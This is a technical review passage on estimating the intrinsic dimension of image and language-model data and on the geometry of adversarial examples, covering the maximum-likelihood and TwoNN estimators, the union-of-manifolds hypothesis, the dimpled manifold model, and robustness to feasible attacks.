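Suppose that a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The logarithms of 1/0.3 and 1/0.7 are 1.20 and 0.36, their average is 0.78, and the estimated dimension is 1/0.78, or 1.3. If the distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the average falls to 0.16 and the estimate rises to 6.1. A single point gives only a rough estimate, so researchers combine the estimates from many points, usually by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. This gives more weight to low estimates. For these two points the result is 2.1, compared with an ordinary average of 3.7.

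The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, uses only the ratio $\mu = T_2/T_1$ of a point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. The chance that this ratio exceeds $m$ is $m^{-d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. On a line, half the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first, but with $d = 20$ the median ratio is only 1.035. A plot of $-\ln$ of the share of points whose ratio exceeds $m$ against $\ln m$ should be a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) treats TwoNN as the maximum-likelihood method with $k = 2$ and shows that both methods estimate the same quantity. Both methods assume that the data are about equally dense throughout each small neighbourhood.

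### Low estimates for images

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood method to the standard image datasets in 2021. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. They estimated the dataset's intrinsic dimension at 26 using three nearest neighbours and 43 using ten or twenty. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the estimates ranged from 7 to 13.

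Pope and colleagues checked the method using BigGAN, a generative model that turns a list of 128 numbers into a photograph. They held most of the numbers at zero and varied the rest, so the images could not have more dimensions than there were free numbers. With ten free numbers, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled near 10. For several other subjects they stayed below 10, either because the method was inaccurate or because the generator did not fully use all ten numbers. Three other estimators did worse on the basenjis, so Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the four methods gave dimension estimates of 7, 11, 21 and 96.

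A check at ten dimensions doesn't show that the method works at 40 or 100. In a further test with 10,000 basenji pictures and twenty neighbours, the estimated dimension was 19 for 16 free numbers, 28 for 32, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128. An estimate of about 30 could therefore come from data with 32 dimensions or many more.

The method underestimates the dimension of high-dimensional data because such data are always sparse. Halving the distance between neighbours takes about $2^d$ times as many points. With 100 dimensions, no dataset is large enough to provide close neighbours, so the balls around most points extend past the edge of the data, and the number of points in a ball grows more slowly than $r^d$. For this reason, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats TwoNN estimates from finite samples as lower bounds. The paper also estimates the dimension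 of the regions a classifier assigns to a class.

Two later works tested the maximum-likelihood method on data of known dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared ten estimators on 24 artificial manifolds. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used artificial images of squares and blurred blobs. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Pope and colleagues, who also added noise of known dimension to CIFAR-10.

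| Data | Known dimension | Maximum-likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic shape | 10 | 9 |
| Cubic shape | 70 | 36 |
| Images of blobs | 100 | 35 to 40 |
| Generated basenjis | at most 128 | 20 to 32 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | at least 2,560 | 136 to 197 |

Other estimators make different errors. Local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions in which the data vary within each small neighbourhood, estimated 71 dimensions for the 70-dimensional shape. But it estimated 2 for a one-dimensional spiral, where TwoNN was correct, and 18 for the 100-dimensional blobs.

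Stanczuk and colleagues proposed an estimator based on a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Given a slightly noisy image, the model computes the direction of change that would increase the image's probability fastest. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this direction points back to the manifold at a right angle as the noise shrinks to zero. They therefore made thousands of slightly noisy copies of one image, collected the direction for each copy, and counted the independent directions. That count estimates the codimension, and subtracting it from the total number of dimensions gives an estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

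This method gave 98 for the 100-dimensional blobs and 100 for squares of the same dimension. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while maximum likelihood gave 13 to 14 for the whole dataset. Stanczuk and colleagues then trained autoencoders with latent codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at lengths of 14 and 38, the estimates from maximum likelihood and local principal component analysis, and it levelled off near 152. Hassler Whitney proved in 1944 that $2d$ numbers are enough to describe any smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, so if the digits had only 14 dimensions, an ideal autoencoder would need at most 28 numbers. Real autoencoders aren't ideal, so the experiment doesn't confirm the figure of 152, but it suggests that 14 is too low.

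### Dimension depends on the scale

The disagreement may arise partly because the methods measure the data at different scales. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper, illustrates this with noisy points scattered around a curve in three-dimensional space. From far away, the points look like a one-dimensional curve. Closer up, the noise becomes visible and they seem to have two dimensions, then three.

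Camera sensors add noise to every photograph. *3L-D* (2026), a dataset of photographs taken at light levels from daylight to near darkness, includes estimates of intrinsic dimension for each level. It notes that noise adds random directions at the finest scale, where nearest-neighbour estimators operate. At a fine enough scale, noisy photographs vary in as many directions as they have pixel values, so an estimate of their intrinsic dimension is useful only together with the distance at which it was measured.

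For MNIST, the maximum-likelihood method uses distances between different people's handwriting, while the diffusion method uses tiny changes to a single image. Each estimate could be roughly right at its own scale. But the difference in scale can't fully explain the gap between the estimates, because maximum likelihood also gave less than half the true dimension for the noiseless blobs.

### Several manifolds instead of one

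A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a handwritten 8 can probably vary in more ways than a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. They estimated the dimension of each class with the maximum-likelihood method, and the estimates differed widely between classes in five of six datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The exception was SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Estimates from random subsets of the same class varied much less than estimates from different classes, so chance doesn't explain the differences. The estimator's bias grows with the true dimension, however, so it could still distort the size of the differences.

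A single dimension estimate for a whole dataset can hide such differences. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers by varying all of BigGAN's latent numbers (120 in their version) and another 64,000 by varying only a few. The estimated dimension was 22 for the first set and 3 for the second, but 5 for the two together, which describes neither set well. The combined figure is close to what the formula would predict, since averaging the reciprocals of 22 and 3 and inverting the result gives 5.3.

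Brown and colleagues also argued that there are gaps between the manifolds. One can gradually reshape any handwritten 2 into any other 2, but reshaping a 2 into an 8 will probably produce shapes that are neither along the way. These gaps are a problem for the usual kind of generator, which draws a point from a connected latent space and turns it into an image with a continuous function. Brown and colleagues proved that such a generator's possible outputs also form a connected set, so if the real images form separate pieces, it has to produce some images in between.

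Suppose the real data consist of two clusters, near $-1$ and $1$, and the generator is $\tanh(cz)$, where $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution. With $c = 10$, about 12% of its outputs fall between $-0.9$ and $0.9$. With $c = 100$ only 1.2% do, but no finite $c$ brings the share to zero. A steep generator can therefore make unrealistic outputs rare. They matter more when a method searches the latent space or moves through it in small steps, because it may stop in a gap between clusters.

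Brown and colleagues tested for gaps by comparing generators trained separately on each class with a single generator trained on all classes, using the same total computation for both. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images more closely resemble real ones.

| Generators | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 19.1 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
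| One per random group | 23.7 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |

Training a separate generator on each class improved results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while splitting the data at random made them worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. On SVHN, random groups did at least as well as classes. On CIFAR-100, one generator per class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images in each class. They call disconnected data the simplest explanation for the improvements. But a generator for a single class also has an easier task, and classes connected by regions with little data would probably give similar results. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected, and that the dimension may vary even within one connected piece.

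### Language-model tokens

A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of four open models: GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. They counted how many other tokens lay within each radius of a token and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. On a manifold, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, if the radius is below the manifold's reach, which is small when the manifold curves sharply. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for a token's neighbourhood if the slope changes by a statistically significant amount.

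They also tested a looser model, called a fibre bundle, which allows for small-scale variation around a larger shape. A narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. Under this model, the slope may fall as the radius grows but should never rise, so a significant rise is grounds for rejecting this model too.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, small radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
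|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the rejected tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Some tokens that failed the fibre-bundle test, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either nouns or verbs. Robinson and colleagues suggest that tokens with more than one meaning or role may sit where differently shaped parts of the space meet.

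The manifold test rejected only 0.10% to 0.14% of each model's tokens. At the significance level of 0.001, chance alone would produce rejections at about that rate if the p-values weren't corrected for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues state that they corrected them. Even if they didn't, the smallest p-value for each model would remain below 0.01 after multiplication by the number of tokens. The tests therefore give good evidence of irregularities at a few tokens, but not at the majority. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that an irregularity may also be a place where a smooth manifold curves sharply, and they had to estimate the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

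They also argue that the dimension varies too much from token to token for the tokens to lie on a single manifold. At small radii, a quarter of GPT2's tokens had estimates of 20 or less and a quarter had 531 or more. But 50,000 points are far too few to fill hundreds of dimensions, so these estimates are probably inaccurate. Llemma7B's quartiles were all 4,096, the ambient dimension.

### Estimates that rise through a network

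Estimates of the dimension of a network's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, usually rise through the early layers and fall in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension cannot rise in this way, though some researchers have interpreted the peak in the estimates as a phase in which the network forms abstractions.

Their proof uses the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz, which means that a layer $f$ never increases the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor $L$. All the data within a distance $r$ of an input $x$ must then end up within $Lr$ of $f(x)$. If $\mu$ is the share of the data in a region before the layer, $\nu$ the share after it, and $B$ a ball with the given centre and radius, then

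$$\nu\bigl(B(f(x), Lr)\bigr) \;\ge\; \mu\bigl(B(x, r)\bigr) \approx c\,r^d$$

for some constant $c$. If the output had a higher dimension $d'$, the left side would shrink like $r^{d'}$ and would fall below the right side for small enough $r$. The output's dimension is therefore at most $d$. A layer can fold a line or collapse it to a point, but it can't spread it out to fill an area. The result covers linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation. It covers the self-attention layers of language models only when their inputs are bounded. It also holds for a union of manifolds.

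Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found that dimension estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 text prompts. The estimates also rose in ResNet-34, an image network, even within a single class of images. A constant bias in the estimators can't explain these rises, because the true dimension stayed the same or fell. Changes in the estimates between layers therefore don't track changes in the true dimension.

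In the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts through the early layers. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, their ratio is 1.2 and the TwoNN estimate of dimension from that point alone is 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances reduces the ratio to 1.1 and raises the estimate to 10.5.

A Lipschitz layer can raise the estimated dimension by enlarging variation that was too small to affect the estimate. For example, 100 records might be spread over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001. The strip's true dimension is 2, but neighbouring records differ almost entirely in their position along its length, so the estimate is close to 1. A layer that multiplies the width by 1,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2.

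Schulte and Rügamer found that a measure of entropy followed almost the same curve through the layers as the dimension estimates. This entropy is high when the variance of the activations is spread over many directions and low when a few directions account for most of it. They conclude that the estimates reflect how this spread changes, which is a real property of the network but not the intrinsic dimension.

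The strict definition is of little use for language models. Finite sequences of tokens form a countable set, so their activations do too, and any countable set has dimension zero. The claim that these activations lie near a 50-dimensional manifold can only describe how they look at a particular scale.

### What on-manifold methods can still assume

These results undermine exact figures, such as 43 dimensions for ImageNet, and mean that a rise in the estimate between layers can't be read as a rise in dimension. They don't show that data fill the ambient space. If CIFAR-10 had 200 dimensions instead of 20, undirected noise would have 6.5% of its squared length along the manifold instead of 0.65%, and would still point about 75 degrees away from the manifold. Even if MNIST had 152 dimensions in its 784-pixel space, over 80% of the squared length would be off the manifold.

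Pope and colleagues also found evidence of low-dimensional structure without relying on a dimension estimator. They trained networks to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds. The networks needed more training pictures when the number of free latent variables rose from 16 to 128. Increasing the pictures' width from 16 to 256 pixels, while keeping 128 free latent variables, had little effect on how many training pictures the networks needed.

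Showing that data stay close to some smooth surface is easier than showing that they lie on one. *Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) describes a procedure that can certify, with a chosen level of confidence, that a smooth surface runs within a stated distance of the whole set of possible data. The procedure requires repeated measurements of each data point and an assumption about how thinly the data can be spread. It does not prove that the set is itself a manifold, because a set with branches or a solid interior can also have a smooth surface near it.

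A surface close to the data is enough to define a region like the one ManifoldShap uses, but it doesn't determine the tangent directions. The flat line $y = 0$ and the ripple $y = 0.01\sin(100x)$ are never more than 0.01 apart, yet at $x = 0$ their directions differ by 45 degrees. If noise hides details of that size, we can't tell from the data which direction is right. EMaP depends on estimates of tangent directions, as do Bordt and colleagues' gradient measurements on real photographs.

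## Whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and whether that matters

The model $g = x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2)$, trained on records whose two columns always agree, makes no errors on real records but is easy to attack. Suppose $K = 10$ and a lender approves applicants when the output is positive. At the record $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. An attacker who keeps the columns equal has to move to $(0, 0)$ to change the decision, a distance of 1.41. But each step of $(-1, 1)$, at right angles to the data, lowers the output by 21, so moving in that direction reaches the decision boundary after a distance of 0.07. Many researchers think that adversarial examples for neural networks arise in the same way.

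### More directions than the data constrain

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that each class has its own manifold and that an attacker may move any point on it by up to $\epsilon$. To resist every such attack, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, but the tube has as many as the ambient space, and the training data lie only on the manifold. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong at many points close to it. The higher the codimension, the more directions there are off the manifold in which these errors can occur.

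An earlier experiment with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions found adversarial examples on the data manifold. Those spheres have a codimension of only 1, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the experiment had too few samples to cover them.

They also proved that no single boundary is best against every kind of attack. Take two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3, one for each class. In ordinary distance, the safest boundary is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both. But many attacks instead limit the largest change to any one coordinate, and the points within such a limit form a cube. A cube that rests on top of the inner sphere touches the outer one with its corners when half its side, $\Delta$, satisfies

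$$(D+3)\Delta^2 + 4\Delta + 1 = 9.$$

The centre of that cube is equally far from both classes by the attacker's measure, so it lies on the safest boundary against this kind of attack. With $D = 3{,}072$, $\Delta$ is 0.05, so this boundary comes 20 times closer to the inner sphere than the safest boundary against attacks limited in Euclidean distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why a well-known network trained against this kind of attack dropped to 35% accuracy under attacks limited in Euclidean distance.

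*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves a link between codimension and vulnerability for two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The data form several clusters that belong to two classes. Each record starts as a point in $d$ dimensions, and a linear map places it in $D$ dimensions without changing any distances. Each cluster then gets its own small random shift in all $D$ dimensions, and each record gets a little noise.

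The proof starts from the known result that, if such a network trains for long enough, the weights of each unit become a weighted sum of training records. The part of the weights outside the $d$ signal dimensions can then come only from the shifts and the noise. This part hardly matters on ordinary records, because it adds nearly the same constant for every record in a cluster. But an attacker can change that constant by changing the input in directions outside the signal dimensions.

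Haldar and colleagues proved that the attack needed to flip the label gets smaller as the gap $D - d$ grows, even though the network still classifies ordinary test records correctly. The size needed falls towards zero when it is measured as the largest change to any coordinate. For an attack spread evenly over all coordinates, this is because a change of length 1 alters each coordinate by only $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.0026 for an ImageNet photograph. They infer that training on images with needlessly high resolution makes a network more vulnerable.

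The theorem depends on the shifts. If the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, as an earlier theorem by Melamed and colleagues assumed, the weights outside the subspace vanish once training converges. Haldar and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability in the earlier theorem to large starting weights that a finite training run does not remove. But a shift shared by a whole cluster also identifies the cluster, and therefore the class. The vulnerable directions in their own setting thus carry a little information about the label, so the data are not entirely uninformative about them.

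### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training puts the decision boundary so close to the data. Before training, the boundary between two classes runs in a random direction. In a fast "clinging" phase, each misclassified image pulls the boundary towards itself, until the boundary lies almost flat against the image manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends slightly to pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, and this steepness lets a tiny step in that direction change the label.

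The model also explains why most attacks look like noise. Moving a photograph of a cat towards real pictures of guacamole would add green to it, but the shortest way across the boundary is nearly perpendicular to that direction. On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which takes longer and can reduce accuracy because the boundary has to bend more sharply.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. For CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits their model, but the distance was already quite small before training.

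They used the decoder of an autoencoder to find the tangent directions of real images. They then measured how much of an ordinary attack lay in those directions, and how much further an attack had to go when restricted to them. The table compares their results with those expected by chance. The last row is based on a flat boundary and a random subspace with as many dimensions as the autoencoder's code, for which the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{D/d}$.

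| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent share of the attack's length | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Tangent share for a random vector | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Distance of on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Same ratio for a random subspace | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The attacks were nearly perpendicular to the estimated manifold, as almost any vector would be. They were more perpendicular than a random vector only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST, they had about twice as much of their length along the manifold as a random vector. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier can already separate the MNIST digits well. The distances for on-manifold attacks were longer, but by about as much as one would expect if most of the available directions were removed at random. The measurements therefore support the argument from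 codimension, but they provide little evidence that networks develop especially steep outputs perpendicular to the data.

The estimated manifold was also rough. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while the average attack was only 0.30 long. The autoencoder still seems to have found meaningful directions, since attacks along them changed images in ways that random directions would not. An attack that turned an 8 into a 2 darkened parts of the two loops to open them, and one that turned a plane into a ship colored the grass blue.

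### Adversarial examples on the manifold

These pictures raise the possibility that some adversarial examples are realistic images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele had already studied such examples separately from ordinary adversarial examples in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They created a dataset with a known manifold by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly moving, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because a program generated every image from its letter, font and transformations, they could search for the valid letter closest to any adversarial example.

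The letter on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image. The example's distance from the manifold was therefore about the same as the length of the attack, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. Random noise would give almost the same result, so these experiments show where adversarial examples lie, but not why they exist.

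To find on-manifold examples, they searched through the latent codes of a generative model instead of the pixels. Starting from the original image's code $z$, the attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ that makes the classifier $f$ as wrong as possible about the true label $y$ of the decoded image:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\bigr) \qquad \text{with every entry of } \zeta \text{ between } -\eta \text{ and } \eta.$$

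Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ was 0.3. A large enough change to the code could turn a 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that labeled it "6" would be right. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution. They tried to ensure this by training a separate generative model for each class.

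The search succeeded on every dataset, though such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were recognisable, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On photographs of faces, the quality of the generative model limited the results.

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set and that the classifier would have got wrong, so it is an ordinary test error that someone found by searching. More training data reduce such errors, so robustness to on-manifold attacks improves along with test accuracy. Data on the manifold do not constrain the classifier's output away from it, so there is no reason to expect more data to improve robustness to ordinary attacks, which can leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained the same networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and report that on-manifold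 robustness improved with more data while robustness to ordinary attacks did not. They also report that training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on normal test images.

Stutz and colleagues found that improving accuracy with more data did not make their networks less robust, so they disagree with researchers who had argued that a model cannot be both accurate and robust. Their distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold examples also shows a limit of one type of defence, which moves each input to the nearest point on a learned manifold before classifying it. This may remove an off-manifold change, but it would leave an on-manifold example unchanged.

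### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class such as "cat" as all inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat, whether or not they show cats. To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the probability fastest, keeping each pixel within its permitted range, until the probability passes 0.9.

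To measure how many dimensions the samples fill, they mainly use the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 10 and 1 give 1.2 because the samples then spread mostly in one direction.

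| Model | Ambient dimension | Inputs the model assigns to a class | Real photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator gave about 20 dimensions for real CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network's perceptual manifolds. The samples for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, looked like noise, even though they had to match a caption about twice as well as real photographs usually do. A caption of random letters gave a set with about as many dimensions as the caption "a photo of a bedroom" did.

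If the inputs that a network calls cats fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to one of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli calculated this for a simplified case, where the set is a randomly placed $d$-dimensional ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to its surface $\partial\mathcal{E}$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \partial\mathcal{E}\|^2 \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Bigl\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R_{\text{eff}}\Bigr\}^2,$$

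where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that amount, and the second term is the remaining gap if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions, nearly as much as between two random images, and about 50 for one of full dimension.

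The theory predicts that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that these manifolds are further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, none of which had been trained to reduce this dimension. The average squared distance from a random image rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. But even the most robust networks had manifolds with a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio, far above the 10 for real photographs.

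One network resisted attacks on 71% of test images, and a few of its samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140. Another network resisted attacks on 43% of images but still produced samples that looked like noise, with ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes. A network can therefore be moderately robust while its perceptual manifolds remain very large.

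The two confirmed predictions are less independent than they seem. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to the ambient dimension. If the search needs to change the noise only slightly to reach a probability of 0.9, the samples remain almost pure noise and keep that high ratio. A short distance therefore leads to a high measured dimension whatever the shape of the set. Strictly, the set has the ambient dimension for every network, because a network's output is continuous and a small enough change to any of these inputs keeps its probability above 0.9.

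The comparison with people is also uneven, because people recognise cats in drawings and noisy photographs as well as in ordinary photographs. Even so, people would not call the noisy samples cats, and the results show how common such inputs are.

### How close the boundary stays

Another method starts from a real image and measures the distance to the decision boundary in many directions. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare, isolated pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

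The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. For a normally trained network, the changes became visible only after about the 50th direction. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, and it suggests that the boundary is close mostly in off-manifold directions. If the image manifold has 20 dimensions at some image, a 50-dimensional subspace must contain at least 30 independent directions perpendicular to the manifold there.

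Fifty directions are still few compared with 3,072. The distances also exclude directions in which a pixel would pass its limit before the label changed, and these could be up to 60% of the directions sampled for the normally trained network.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the images and made it flatter. It also usually increased the number of classes near an image, so the nearest wrong labels less often resembled the right one. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature far more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

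### Explanations that don't start from the data

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that small changes to the input greatly change the output of ReLU networks with random weights, for a wide range of layer sizes. These networks have not been trained on any data, so clinging to a data manifold can't be necessary for this kind of sensitivity, though it may still affect where a trained network is most sensitive.

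Another explanation is that attacks use real patterns that people don't notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made invisible changes to images so that a network would assign them a chosen wrong class, then trained a new network on the changed images with that class as the label. The new network still classified many normal images correctly. The researchers concluded that the changes contained "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to see.

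Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance $\epsilon$ below the cat images. The attack moves each image down by $2\epsilon$, across the boundary, where it gets the label "guacamole". The new network puts its boundary $\epsilon$ above these relabelled images, which is where the old boundary was, so real cats are on the correct side again. Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with the one based on non-robust features, which they take to correspond to directions off the manifold. But if such a direction helps predict the class of real images, those images must vary along it at least slightly, so it is off the manifold only in the loose sense that they vary little along it.

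Nakkiran (2019) showed that non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example, by constructing some that don't fool other networks. A network trained on these examples with the wrong labels did not work on normal images. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors specific to one network. Shamir and colleagues don't settle why so many others fool several networks, but suggest the reason may be that the networks share an image manifold.

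In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their effects on one target add up.

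They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were active more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In the image network ResNet-18, they had no way to change or directly measure superposition, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activations into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which is indirect evidence that those networks had less superposition. The theory also fits the geometric account fairly well, because the attacks combine features in ways that normal data rarely do.

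### Attackers who face constraints

An attacker who uploads a picture to a website can choose every pixel and doesn't need the result to be statistically natural, so it matters little to them whether the example is on or off the manifold. But someone who alters malware needs a program that still runs, and a fraudster needs a transaction that the bank's systems will accept. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, draws a similar, more abstract distinction between whether a model has a weakness near the data and whether a given kind of attack can reach it.

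A feasible attack is one that respects such constraints. It doesn't have to stay on the data manifold, since a program can work perfectly well and be unlike any in the training data. Feasible attacks are expensive to produce, however. For malware, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, needed 45 seconds for each feasible example and 0.002 seconds for an infeasible one. They therefore asked whether training a model on the cheap, infeasible kind protects it against the feasible kind, and compared three domains:

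- **Text.** The feasible attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy" for "poorly executed comedy". The infeasible one, DeepWordBug, changes letters, as in "pKorly". A spelling checker filtered out 87% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7% of TextFooler's.
- **Botnet traffic.** A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and the model detects its traffic from summaries of network activity. The feasible attack, FENCE, keeps related quantities consistent, so that more packets also means more bytes. The infeasible one, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the model's gradient and ignores these rules. None of its examples satisfied them.
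- **Windows malware.** The feasible attack, AIMED, edits the program file and runs it in isolation to check that it still works. The infeasible attacks were PGD and two versions of a genetic search called MoEvA2, all of which changed only the list of numbers that describes the file.

The table shows the percentage of feasible attacks that each model still classified correctly.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on infeasible attacks | Trained on feasible attacks |
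|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 75.4 to 76.8 | 95.2 |

For botnets, training on infeasible examples protected the model completely. For text, it gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that training on feasible examples gave, and between about a third and just over half against a different synonym attack that neither kind of training had used. For malware, it gave almost no improvement. Quadrupling the number of infeasible examples didn't improve the results for text or malware.

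One version of MoEvA2 obeyed every rule that Dyrmishi and colleagues wrote for the malware features, but it protected the model no better than the version that ignored them. A set of feature values can satisfy all the known rules without describing a buildable program. A tester who checks only such rules may therefore overestimate how realistic the test is.

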